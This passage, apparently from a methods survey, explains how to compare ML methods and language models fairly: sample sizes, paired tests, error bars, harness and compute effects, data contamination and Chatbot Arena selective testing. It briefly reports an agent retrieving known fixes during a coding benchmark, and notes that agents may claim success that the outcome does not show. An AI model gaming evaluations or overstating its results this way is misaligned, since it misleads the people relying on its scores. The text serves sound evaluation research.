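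Data preparation also affected the ranking. The developers tried four alternative preparations, such as filling in missing values or extracting features from dates, and the agreement (tau) between the resulting rankings and the standard one ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. At 0.70, 15 per cent of the pairs changed order, about four times the share attributed to having only 108 tables.

Text length had a much larger effect. The developers compared the rankings from the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most. Tau was about 0.09, so the two rankings ordered about 45 per cent of the pairs differently, close to the 50 per cent expected of unrelated rankings. Going by the trend in the table above, rankings from two random groups of 36 tables would have a tau of about 0.83. Splitting the tables by the number of distinct values in their text columns gave a tau of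 about 0.15.

This seems to be because different tables need different encoders. Where text columns mostly hold short categories, names or codes, a simple encoder that counts fragments of words does very well with a strong learning algorithm such as TabPFN-2.5. Encoders based on large language models reach the top ten on tables where free text is the main type, but there are only five of these. The overall ranking mostly reflects the tables with short text entries because there are more of them.

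An invented example shows how the mix decides the winner. Suppose a simple pipeline is 1 point better than a language-model pipeline on tables with short text and 3 points worse on tables with long text. If a share s of the tables has long text, the simple pipeline's average lead is

1 × (1 − s) − 3 × s = 1 − 4s

The method leads by 0.8 points when 5 per cent of the tables contain long text, and trails by 1 point when half of them do. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different populations of tables. Adding tables in the same proportions makes each figure more precise. Someone who wants to classify customer complaints needs the result for long text, not an average dominated by short codes.

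The choice of datasets also affects the average gap between two methods. Couronné and colleagues compared random forests with logistic regression on 243 two-class datasets from OpenML. The random forests' average AUC was 0.041 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.031 to 0.054. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* reports a gap of 0.061 on 556 OpenML datasets, and 0.077 on the 277 of them with 5 to 110 variables and 50 to 2,500 rows. Both gaps are above the earlier interval, which allows for chance in drawing datasets under one set of selection rules but not for a change in those rules. The studies may also have differed in other ways, such as software. Couronné and colleagues found that random forests did comparatively badly on datasets with fewer than five features, so a rule about the number of features can shift the average.

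Some rules for excluding datasets are hard to notice. Couronné and colleagues removed 22 datasets on which one or both methods failed, for example because a column had too many categories, and eight that took too long to run. Their average therefore describes only datasets that both methods can handle in a reasonable time. They published a flowchart of the exclusions, so readers can judge whether the exclusions matter.

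### Choosing the number of datasets in advance

Once researchers have decided on a population, they can calculate how many datasets to draw from it. Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, developed a procedure for optimisation algorithms, where test problems take the place of datasets. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference between two methods that would matter in practice.

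The researcher also needs an estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the paired differences across datasets, and has to choose the power, which is the chance of detecting the smallest important difference if it exists. Campelo and Wanner look for the smallest number of datasets at which a paired t-test has this power. For large numbers, Couronné and colleagues give a simple approximation. If δ is the smallest difference that matters,

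N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

At 5 per cent significance, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85.

Across the 243 datasets, the difference in accuracy between random forests and logistic regression had a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. To detect a difference of 2 points, a new study of a similar pair of methods would need

7.85 × 6.7² / 2² = 88.1

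or 89 datasets. Comparing more methods requires a stricter significance level and therefore more datasets. To guarantee the chosen power for every test, Campelo and Wanner divide the level by the number of comparisons. The table applies this to the approximate formula, with the same standard deviation.

| Smallest difference that matters | One comparison | A new method against three rivals | All six pairs of four methods |
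|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| 2 points | 89 | 118 | 136 |
| 1 point | 353 | 470 | 544 |

The exact calculation requires two to four more datasets, which matters mainly in the top row. Comparing a new method only with its rivals, and not the rivals with each other, saves 18 datasets at 2 points.

The formula also gives the smallest difference an existing benchmark can detect. With a standard deviation of 6.7 points, that is about 1.2 points for 243 datasets and about 2.6 for 51. Four datasets, the number in many forecasting papers, could not reliably detect a difference of even 9 points. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) judged that the 10 to 15 datasets in many comparison studies were probably not enough, and the top row of the table supports this unless only large differences matter.

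These numbers depend on the estimate of σ. Random forests and logistic regression work very differently, so the gap between them varies a lot from dataset to dataset. Two gradient-boosting programs would usually perform more alike, so a study of them would need fewer datasets to detect the same difference. A small pilot study can estimate σ for the methods being compared, but pilots often underestimate it, as they did for repeated training runs. The calculation also assumes that the datasets are drawn at random, so its guarantee doesn't apply to 89 datasets that a researcher chose after seeing the results.

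Campelo and Wanner tested their procedure on a program that schedules jobs on machines and improves each schedule by making six kinds of random change. They compared the full program with 21 variants that lacked one or two kinds of change, and decided that a difference of half a standard deviation would matter. They aimed for 80 per cent power on average over the 21 tests, with Holm's correction. This target is less demanding than 80 per cent power for every test, and it required 57 of the 200 available problems. Twelve variants were significantly worse than the full program. The six variants that could not move a job to another place in the schedule were all worse by about 50 per cent or more.

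They ran every variant ten times on each problem, then added runs one at a time to whichever variant contributed most to the least certain comparison. They stopped when every difference on that problem had a standard error of at most 5 per cent, or when the problem had used up its 1,100 runs. Only three of the 57 problems reached that limit. A follow-up on all 200 problems could detect differences of a quarter of a standard deviation, but those problems included the 57 that had prompted it.

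### Small suites that stand in for large ones

Running every method on hundreds of datasets takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look for a small suite that gives the same ranking. Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *SELECTOR*, began with a problem in numerical optimisation. They ran three algorithms, RSPSO, CMA-ES and DE, on five commonly used suites. RSPSO was best on two suites, DE was best on one, and the other two showed no significant differences, so a researcher could support any of these conclusions by choosing the suite.

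The 222 problems in the five suites were also very repetitive. When Cenikj and colleagues grouped them by mathematical properties, such as how widely good solutions are scattered, 190 fell into one group. They split this group into 21 smaller ones and took one problem from each. They also tried methods that link similar problems and choose a set so that every problem left out is linked to one in the set. Comparisons of the algorithms then gave consistent results. For example, in the 30 suites chosen by one of these methods, RSPSO and DE never differed significantly, while RSPSO and CMA-ES differed significantly in 25.

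Consistent results can still be wrong. The suites in that example had only 11 or 12 problems each, and with so few, the Nemenyi test misses many real differences. On all 222 problems, RSPSO was significantly better than DE. But that result is biased toward RSPSO, because 120 of the problems are five versions each of 24 functions from one of the two suites on which RSPSO had won.

Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, measured how closely the ranking of methods on a small suite matches their ranking on the full collection. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They described each dataset by features that do not depend on the methods under test. One strategy starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding the one least like any already chosen. Another groups similar datasets and takes the most typical one from each group.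 They repeated every selection 200 times, each time holding out a fifth of the datasets.

The table shows the average correlation for suites of 2 to 20 datasets, calculated from the reported totals, and the number of datasets a typical strategy needed to reach 0.90. In the last column, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, not just the average, had to reach 0.90.

| Field | Full collection | Random choice | Best strategy | Datasets needed | Datasets needed, cautious |
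|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 datasets, 35 methods | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 datasets, 31 models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 datasets, 9 methods | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15 | more than 20 |

In time-series classification, the best strategy reached 0.95 with only five datasets. The gains over random choice were statistically clear in the first two fields, but random choice already did well there. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, no strategy beat random choice on this measure, probably because the features were poor predictors of which method would do well. A typical strategy also needed half the collection to reach 0.90.

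A high correlation over 35 methods can hide changes in the order of the best methods, since most of it comes from separating good methods from poor ones. Small suites are therefore more useful for screening out weak methods during development than for deciding between the best two. They are also chosen to reproduce the full collection's ranking, so a suite that matched *STRABLE*'s ranking perfectly would still favour the pipelines that work best on short text.

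## Language models: the same questions under different test set-ups

Tests of language models usually compare models that companies have already trained, so Dietterich's trained-model question applies, and each test item is a block. Pairing is easy because every model can answer every item. Keeping the other test conditions equal is harder because scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and time limits and scores its answers.

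### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard paired test when answers are either right or wrong. It sorts the questions into four groups by whether each model answered correctly. The table gives the counts for one of the 11 language pairs in Williams's comparison of a graph neural network with a large language model. The 1,000 questions use sentences that mix Danish and English.

| | Language model right | Language model wrong | Total |
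|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network right | 589 | 198 | 787 |
| Graph network wrong | 159 | 54 | 213 |
| Total | 748 | 252 | 1,000 |

The graph network leads by 3.9 points, 78.7 per cent to 74.8. On 643 questions the two models did equally well, so those questions don't favour either one. The other 357 split 198 to 159. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

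χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 38² / 357 = 4.04

The threshold at the 5 per cent level is 3.84, and the p-value is 0.044, so the difference is just significant. But this is one of 11 language pairs, and after Holm's correction only the difference on Turkish and English (p = 0.00067) remains significant.

Pairing improves precision only if the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, and here they don't. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 58.9 per cent of the questions (0.787 × 0.748), which matches the observed share. The standard error of the gap is therefore 1.89 points with or without pairing.

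Two similar language models would normally share more mistakes. If a pair with the same two accuracies disagreed on only 161 questions, split 100 to 61, the statistic would be 8.97, the p-value 0.003 and the standard error 1.26 points. An unpaired comparison would need 2.2 times as many questions to be that precise. Because the accuracies are the same in both cases, readers can't tell which case applies unless developers publish the results for each question, or at least the correlation between the models' scores.

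### Error bars on benchmark scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. Other researchers make the same assumption about datasets. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the analysis with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Their scores are percentages, with standard errors in brackets.

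| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 65.5 (0.7) | 63.0 (0.7) | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 83.6 (3.2) | 86.7 (3.0) | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | 75.3 (1.6) | 78.0 (1.5) | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH is distinguishable from chance, although Dreadnought leads on the other two benchmarks by wider margins. On MATH, the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5, so pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

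Few developers published error bars when Miller wrote. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller found that some of its intervals were too wide because the report used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on scores that allow partial credit. Others were probably too narrow because it treated related questions as independent.

### Questions that come in groups

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the questions carry less information than their number suggests. The clustered standard error allows for this. It adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

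SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²)

If the scores in a group rise and fall together, the sums within groups are large. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller calculated both standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio, which gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

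| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, attributes the threefold ratio to repeated sampling of the same question, but in Miller's data the ratio comes from different questions about the same passage.

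Williams's mouse videos are a more extreme case, with 20,343 test examples but only 176 independent units. If all the examples in a unit gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the standard error 10.8 times too small. The t for the comparison between logistic regression and the small neural network would then have been about 9.4 instead of 0.87. Williams calls averaging within each unit conservative and notes that estimating how closely the seconds resemble each other instead would recover some of the lost sample size.

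The questions are also grouped by language pair. Of all 7,920 questions, only the language model was right on 1,536 and only the graph network on 1,428. McNemar's test on these totals gives the language model's 1.4-point lead a p-value of 0.049, which is just significant. Treating the language pairs as a random factor instead of a fixed one raises the standard error of that lead from 0.69 to 0.90 points and the p-value to about 0.16.

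### Asking the same question several times

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n questions, with K answers to each, as follows:

variance = (variance of difficulty between questions + answer noise / K) / n

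Repeated answers to the same question reduce only the answer noise, not the variance due to question difficulty, just as repeated runs on the same dataset reduce only the noise between runs. Miller's example assumes that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The difficulty variance is then 1/12, and the noise variance with one answer per question is 1/6. Taking two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and taking four halves it, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

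Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models 80 per cent of the time, assuming no answer noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. With the answer noise from the example, the test needs considerably more questions.

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,900 | 3,900 |
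| 4 | about 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 10 | about 1,260 | 12,600 |

Adding new questions uses computing more efficiently than collecting repeated answers, as adding new datasets did. But if a benchmark has only 198 questions, repetition is the only option. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and even unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6.

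Some testers set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in a model's answers. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. If the model would get a true-or-false question right 60 per cent of the time, a temperature of zero makes it always right, and at 40 per cent it makes it always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

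Setting the temperature to zero does not make runs identical either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus studied agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They collected 60,000 runs, enough for each of the six combinations to attempt every problem 20 times. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, and some of these may be noise.

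Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical test pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. With errors that small, a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the true score only 57 to 76 per cent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends comparing two samples of answers from the same model as a check. There is no true difference between them, so if the test keeps finding one, something is wrong with the error estimate or the test conditions.

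### Prompts, scoring, attempts and effort

Two teams can use the same questions and still run different tests. They may differ in whether they include worked examples in the prompt, and in whether they ask the model for its reasoning first or only for the answer.

The scoring software has to find the final answer in the model's text. Suppose it misses 3 per cent of model A's right answers because A writes "one half" where the program expects 0.5. If A's true score is 80 per cent, its measured score will be 77.6. Model B, which writes numbers as digits, loses nothing. Adding more questions would not correct this error, and would make the false gap look more certain.

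With agents, the tester also has to decide what counts as success. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of everything it did, from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A harness that scores the final message can therefore give the same agent a higher score than one that checks the database.

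The number of attempts can change a score even more. Averaging several attempts makes a score more precise without raising it, but counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With difficulty spread evenly, as in Miller's example, a model that averages 50 per cent on one attempt would get 75 per cent with three attempts and 83 per cent with five. A developer who reports the best of five against a rival's single attempt could claim a lead of 33 points over an identical model.

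Reasoning effort is a setting on many recent models that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. It is similar to the tuning budget in optimiser comparisons. More effort usually costs more, and a user with a fixed budget may prefer the model that does best at low effort. Setting two models to "high" does not equalise their effort, because each company decides what "high" means. Testers can instead report each model's score and cost, preferably at several settings.

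### Computing resources

When an agent writes and runs programs, the size of the computer it uses affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a controlled test of this effect. The company's engineers had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, and most of those errors had nothing to do with the model's ability.

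The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly. The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks, with six different limits.

| Limit on resources | Tasks lost to system errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
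|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while system errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it could not solve before, for example by installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

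The memory limit also favours some models over others. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before they have written any code. Others avoid this by writing the mathematics themselves. Giving every model the same limit does not remove this interaction between model and test conditions.

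The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less computing. In ten runs on each of 227 problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. Even that threshold may be too low for scores from a single run, given the differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Anthropic's engineers also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but did not measure this.

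System errors can also lead to incomplete tables. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure faults. A model that solves 334 of those 477 scores 70.0 per cent. Its score on all 500 would be between 66.8 and 71.4 per cent, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it solved. If those problems need unusually complicated software, they are probably not a random sample.

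### Questions whose answers have leaked

Subtracting two models' scores on the same question removes the effect of its difficulty, but this assumes that the question is equally new to both models. If it was in one model's training data, that model may remember the answer. Suppose model A can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions and model B can solve 62 per cent. If A has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent. A paired test with enough questions will then correctly show that A does better on this benchmark, which is misleading because B can solve more of the questions without memorised answers. One check is to split the questions by date. If A leads only on questions published before its training ended, memory is a likely explanation.

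Agents can also look up answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, for 63 per cent of the problems it solved. Cursor then blocked access to the code's history and restricted access to the internet.

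| | Open access | Restricted access | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The result is more credible because it is unfavorable to Cursor's own model. Opus retrieved answers to problems worth about 55 points, but its score fell only 14 points when access was restricted, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those problems unaided. Composer depended more on open access, so the restriction widened the gap between the two models from 12.4 points to 19.0.

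Because the table crosses two models with two sets of test conditions, the analysis of variance can separate their effects. The conditions account for 54 per cent of the variation among the four scores, the choice of model for 44 per cent, and the interaction for 2 per cent. These shares apply only to this table, and the conditions would have accounted for more if the two models had scored closer together.

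Faulty questions are a further problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Opus scored more than 70 per cent even with restricted access, so if Cursor used the whole benchmark, Opus must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. It could have done so because the tests accepted wrong solutions or because it remembered the solutions. A task that every model fails does not affect McNemar's test, which ignores questions on which the models do equally well, but a task that can be passed only by remembering the answer favours a model that has seen it.

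### A common harness or each model's best set-up

Researchers who want to compare models usually run them all in one test harness, so the prompts, tools and limits are the same. Any gap in the scores is then due to differences between the models under those conditions. Using one harness also makes the test easier for other researchers to repeat.

The objection to a common harness is that it can favor some models over others. Companies often train a model to use particular tools, and it may do worse with tools that work differently. Anthropic, for example, offers its own coding agent, Claude Code, for its Claude models. Epoch AI says that measuring the most advanced abilities requires products like this one, but acknowledges that using them makes results harder to reproduce. Buyers also need to know how well the whole product works.

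Optimiser researchers settled a similar argument by counting the tuning protocol as part of the method. By the same logic, a model in its own harness is a different entry from the same model in a common one, and a table can include both if it labels them clearly. The most informative design runs every model in every harness. It shows which model does best on average, how much each gains from its own harness, and whether the ranking changes between harnesses. But the number of benchmark runs grows quickly. Four models in four harnesses, with ten runs of each combination, need 160 runs of the whole benchmark.

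Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, compare finished products on common questions about the US midterm elections. Their analysis covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Accuracy differed substantially between these platforms and between questions in English and Spanish.

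For a voter, the product is the right thing to test. But differences between products don't show which language model is best informed, because each product also has its own search system, instructions and safeguards. A developer interface, which lets programs send questions directly, may leave out instructions and safeguards that the company adds to its public chatbot. Testers who use either the interface or the chatbot to draw conclusions about the other should put a sample of the same questions to both.

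The number of answers also overstates the effective sample size. Each platform gave 21,696 answers on average, but the questions concern 63 races. If a chatbot has the wrong registration deadline for one state, it may repeat the mistake in hundreds of answers. For conclusions about elections in general, the number of independent units is closer to 63 than to 21,696.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

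Companies may also have unequal access to the test itself. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each vote is a block of two models compared on one prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

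Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score, as in metric learning, even if the versions are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The 95 per cent interval on each rating extended about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical versions would be overrated by about 21 points on average.

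In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It points out that the intervals for the two copies overlap. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also says that the simulation by Singh and colleagues exaggerated the gain because they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes arrive.

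The argument about new votes is sound. If a company picks the best of 27 versions and that version then receives twice as many new votes as it already had, the overstatement falls to a third of its original size, or about 7 points. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, such as publishing every private score and allowing no more than three versions at a time. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

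The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all test prompts on the site, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of the votes, whereas the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9 per cent, and attributes a figure of 8.8 per cent to Singh and colleagues. Most of this gap arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models; adding the open-weight ones brings the total to about 39 per cent.

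These data can help a company train a model for the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the style of the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues partly answer this by citing a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

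New votes do not remove the advantage of testing versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The variants received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that can test 27 variants on the site's own users can do much more tuning than one that submits a single model, though LMArena considers it a good thing that the site helps companies find their best model.

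## Ten public leaderboards re-examined

Even when every model answers the same questions under the same conditions, first place on a leaderboard usually means only that a model has the best average score. Readers often assume more, such as that it wins on most datasets. Oh (2026) tested such assumptions in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, using ten public leaderboards in which all models share the same datasets.

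Oh took the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or the top 14 on the two forecasting ones, and compared every pair, for a total of 1,702 comparisons. "Dataset" has a loose meaning here. In HELM MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the datasets are its 57 school and university subjects. In VBench, a test of video generators, they are 16 aspects of quality.

### Three checks on a lead

Suppose three models get the following percentages right on eight datasets.

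| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 | 81 | 76 | 93 | 70 | 64 | 85 | 59 | 77.00 |
| Model B | 78 | 79 | 77 | 94 | 71 | 65 | 86 | 60 | 76.25 |
| Model C | 87 | 80 | 75 | 92 | 69 | 63 | 86 | 60 | 76.50 |
| A minus B | 10 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| A minus C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |

A ranks first. Oh's checks apply to each of its leads separately:

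- **Effect size.** Cohen's d is the average of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation.
- **Win share.** This is the share of datasets on which the leader scores higher.
- **Breakdown point.** This is the smallest share of datasets whose removal wipes out or reverses the lead. To find it, one removes the datasets that favour the leader most, one at a time.

| Check | Passes if above | A over B | A over C |
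|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 | 0.75 / 3.88 = 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.93 = 0.54 |
| Win share | 60% | 2 of 8 = 25% | 6 of 8 = 75% |
| Breakdown point | 20% | 1 of 8 = 12.5% | 4 of 8 = 50% |

A's lead over B is the larger of the two, but it fails all three checks, and Oh calls a pair fragile if the lead fails at least one. Without dataset 1, B would be ahead by 0.57 points.

An effect size of 0.2 means a gap one fifth as large as the variation from task to task, although Oh describes it as slightly exceeding that variation. If the paired differences follow a bell curve, a model with this effect size wins on about 58 per cent of datasets.

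On the same assumption, and with many datasets, the three thresholds differ in strictness. A model needs an effect size of about 0.25 to win on 60 per cent of the datasets, and about 0.35 to stay ahead when the fifth of the datasets where it does best is removed. The breakdown point should therefore be the hardest check to pass, and on eight of the ten leaderboards pairs failed it more often than either of the other two.

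The breakdown point also describes a worst case. Removing one dataset at random would reverse the order of A and B only one time in eight. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that deleting 0.003 per cent of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change the leader, but they searched for the votes whose removal would have the most effect. Such a result shows that a lead is narrow compared with the variation in the data, not that the deleted votes were wrong.

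### What the checks found

The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each check. The last column gives the percentage that differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Effect size | Win share | Breakdown point | At least one | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 75 |
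| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 | 64 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 | 49 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 | 9 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 | 36 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| TabArena, three or more classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 7 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 | 44 |
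| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52 per cent) failed at least one check. The ten leaderboards come from only seven benchmarks, since TabArena supplies three and TSFM-Bench two.

The Wilcoxon test and the checks often give different results, because the test measures how strong the evidence for a difference is and the checks describe the difference itself. On Open ASR, the test separated 17 of the 190 pairs, but 103 pairs passed all three checks. So at least 86 pairs passed every check even though the lead, measured on eight datasets, could have been due to chance. On the forecasting benchmark with squared error, at least 36 of the 91 pairs were significantly different but failed at least one check.

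The forecasting figures for the Wilcoxon test are probably too high. The 72 "datasets" are 18 datasets, each tested at several forecast lengths, and a model that does well at one length usually does well at the others. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoided repeating datasets this way in their own forecasting benchmark, *fev-bench*, because it creates correlated tasks that add little information.

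The TabArena regression results have a different problem. Oh averaged raw errors in different units, so the datasets with the largest errors dominate the average. If one dataset accounts for nearly all of the gap between two models, the effect size is close to 1/√k, where k is the number of datasets. For 13 datasets that is 0.277. Oh's average effect size for these results is 0.28, with a standard deviation across pairs of only 0.04, so a few datasets seem to decide most comparisons. This also explains why only 3 per cent of the pairs failed the effect-size check. TabArena's own ranking uses Elo ratings, which avoid the problem.

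Shchur and colleagues avoid this problem differently. They divide each model's error by a simple baseline's error on the same task and take the geometric mean of these ratios, so that half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another cancel out. Reporting ranks also helps. According to *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a single degenerate series can determine the result of a forecasting benchmark that reports averages, but not of one that reports ranks.

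Leads were least secure among the top-ranked models. On HELM MMLU, 53 per cent of the pairs among the top ten models failed a check, compared with 39 per cent among the top 20 and 20 per cent among the top 60. The top two models' scores differed by only 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a longer list contains more pairs of models that are far apart. Ten neighbours from the middle of the table might be just as hard to tell apart, but Oh did not test this.

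### The choice of error measure

The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and datasets. Changing the measure from absolute to squared error raised the share of fragile pairs from 62 to 75 per cent. Squaring makes an error of 10 count a hundred times as much as an error of 1, so a few large errors can dominate the average.

The best forecast also depends on which of the two measures is used. If a shop sells none of an item on six days out of ten and ten of it on the other four, forecasting 0 every day gives an average absolute error of 4.0, and forecasting 4 gives 4.8. The average squared errors are 40 and 24, so the second forecast is better by that measure. Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimises absolute error, and forecasting their mean minimises squared error, so the choice of measure should depend on what the user needs the forecast for.

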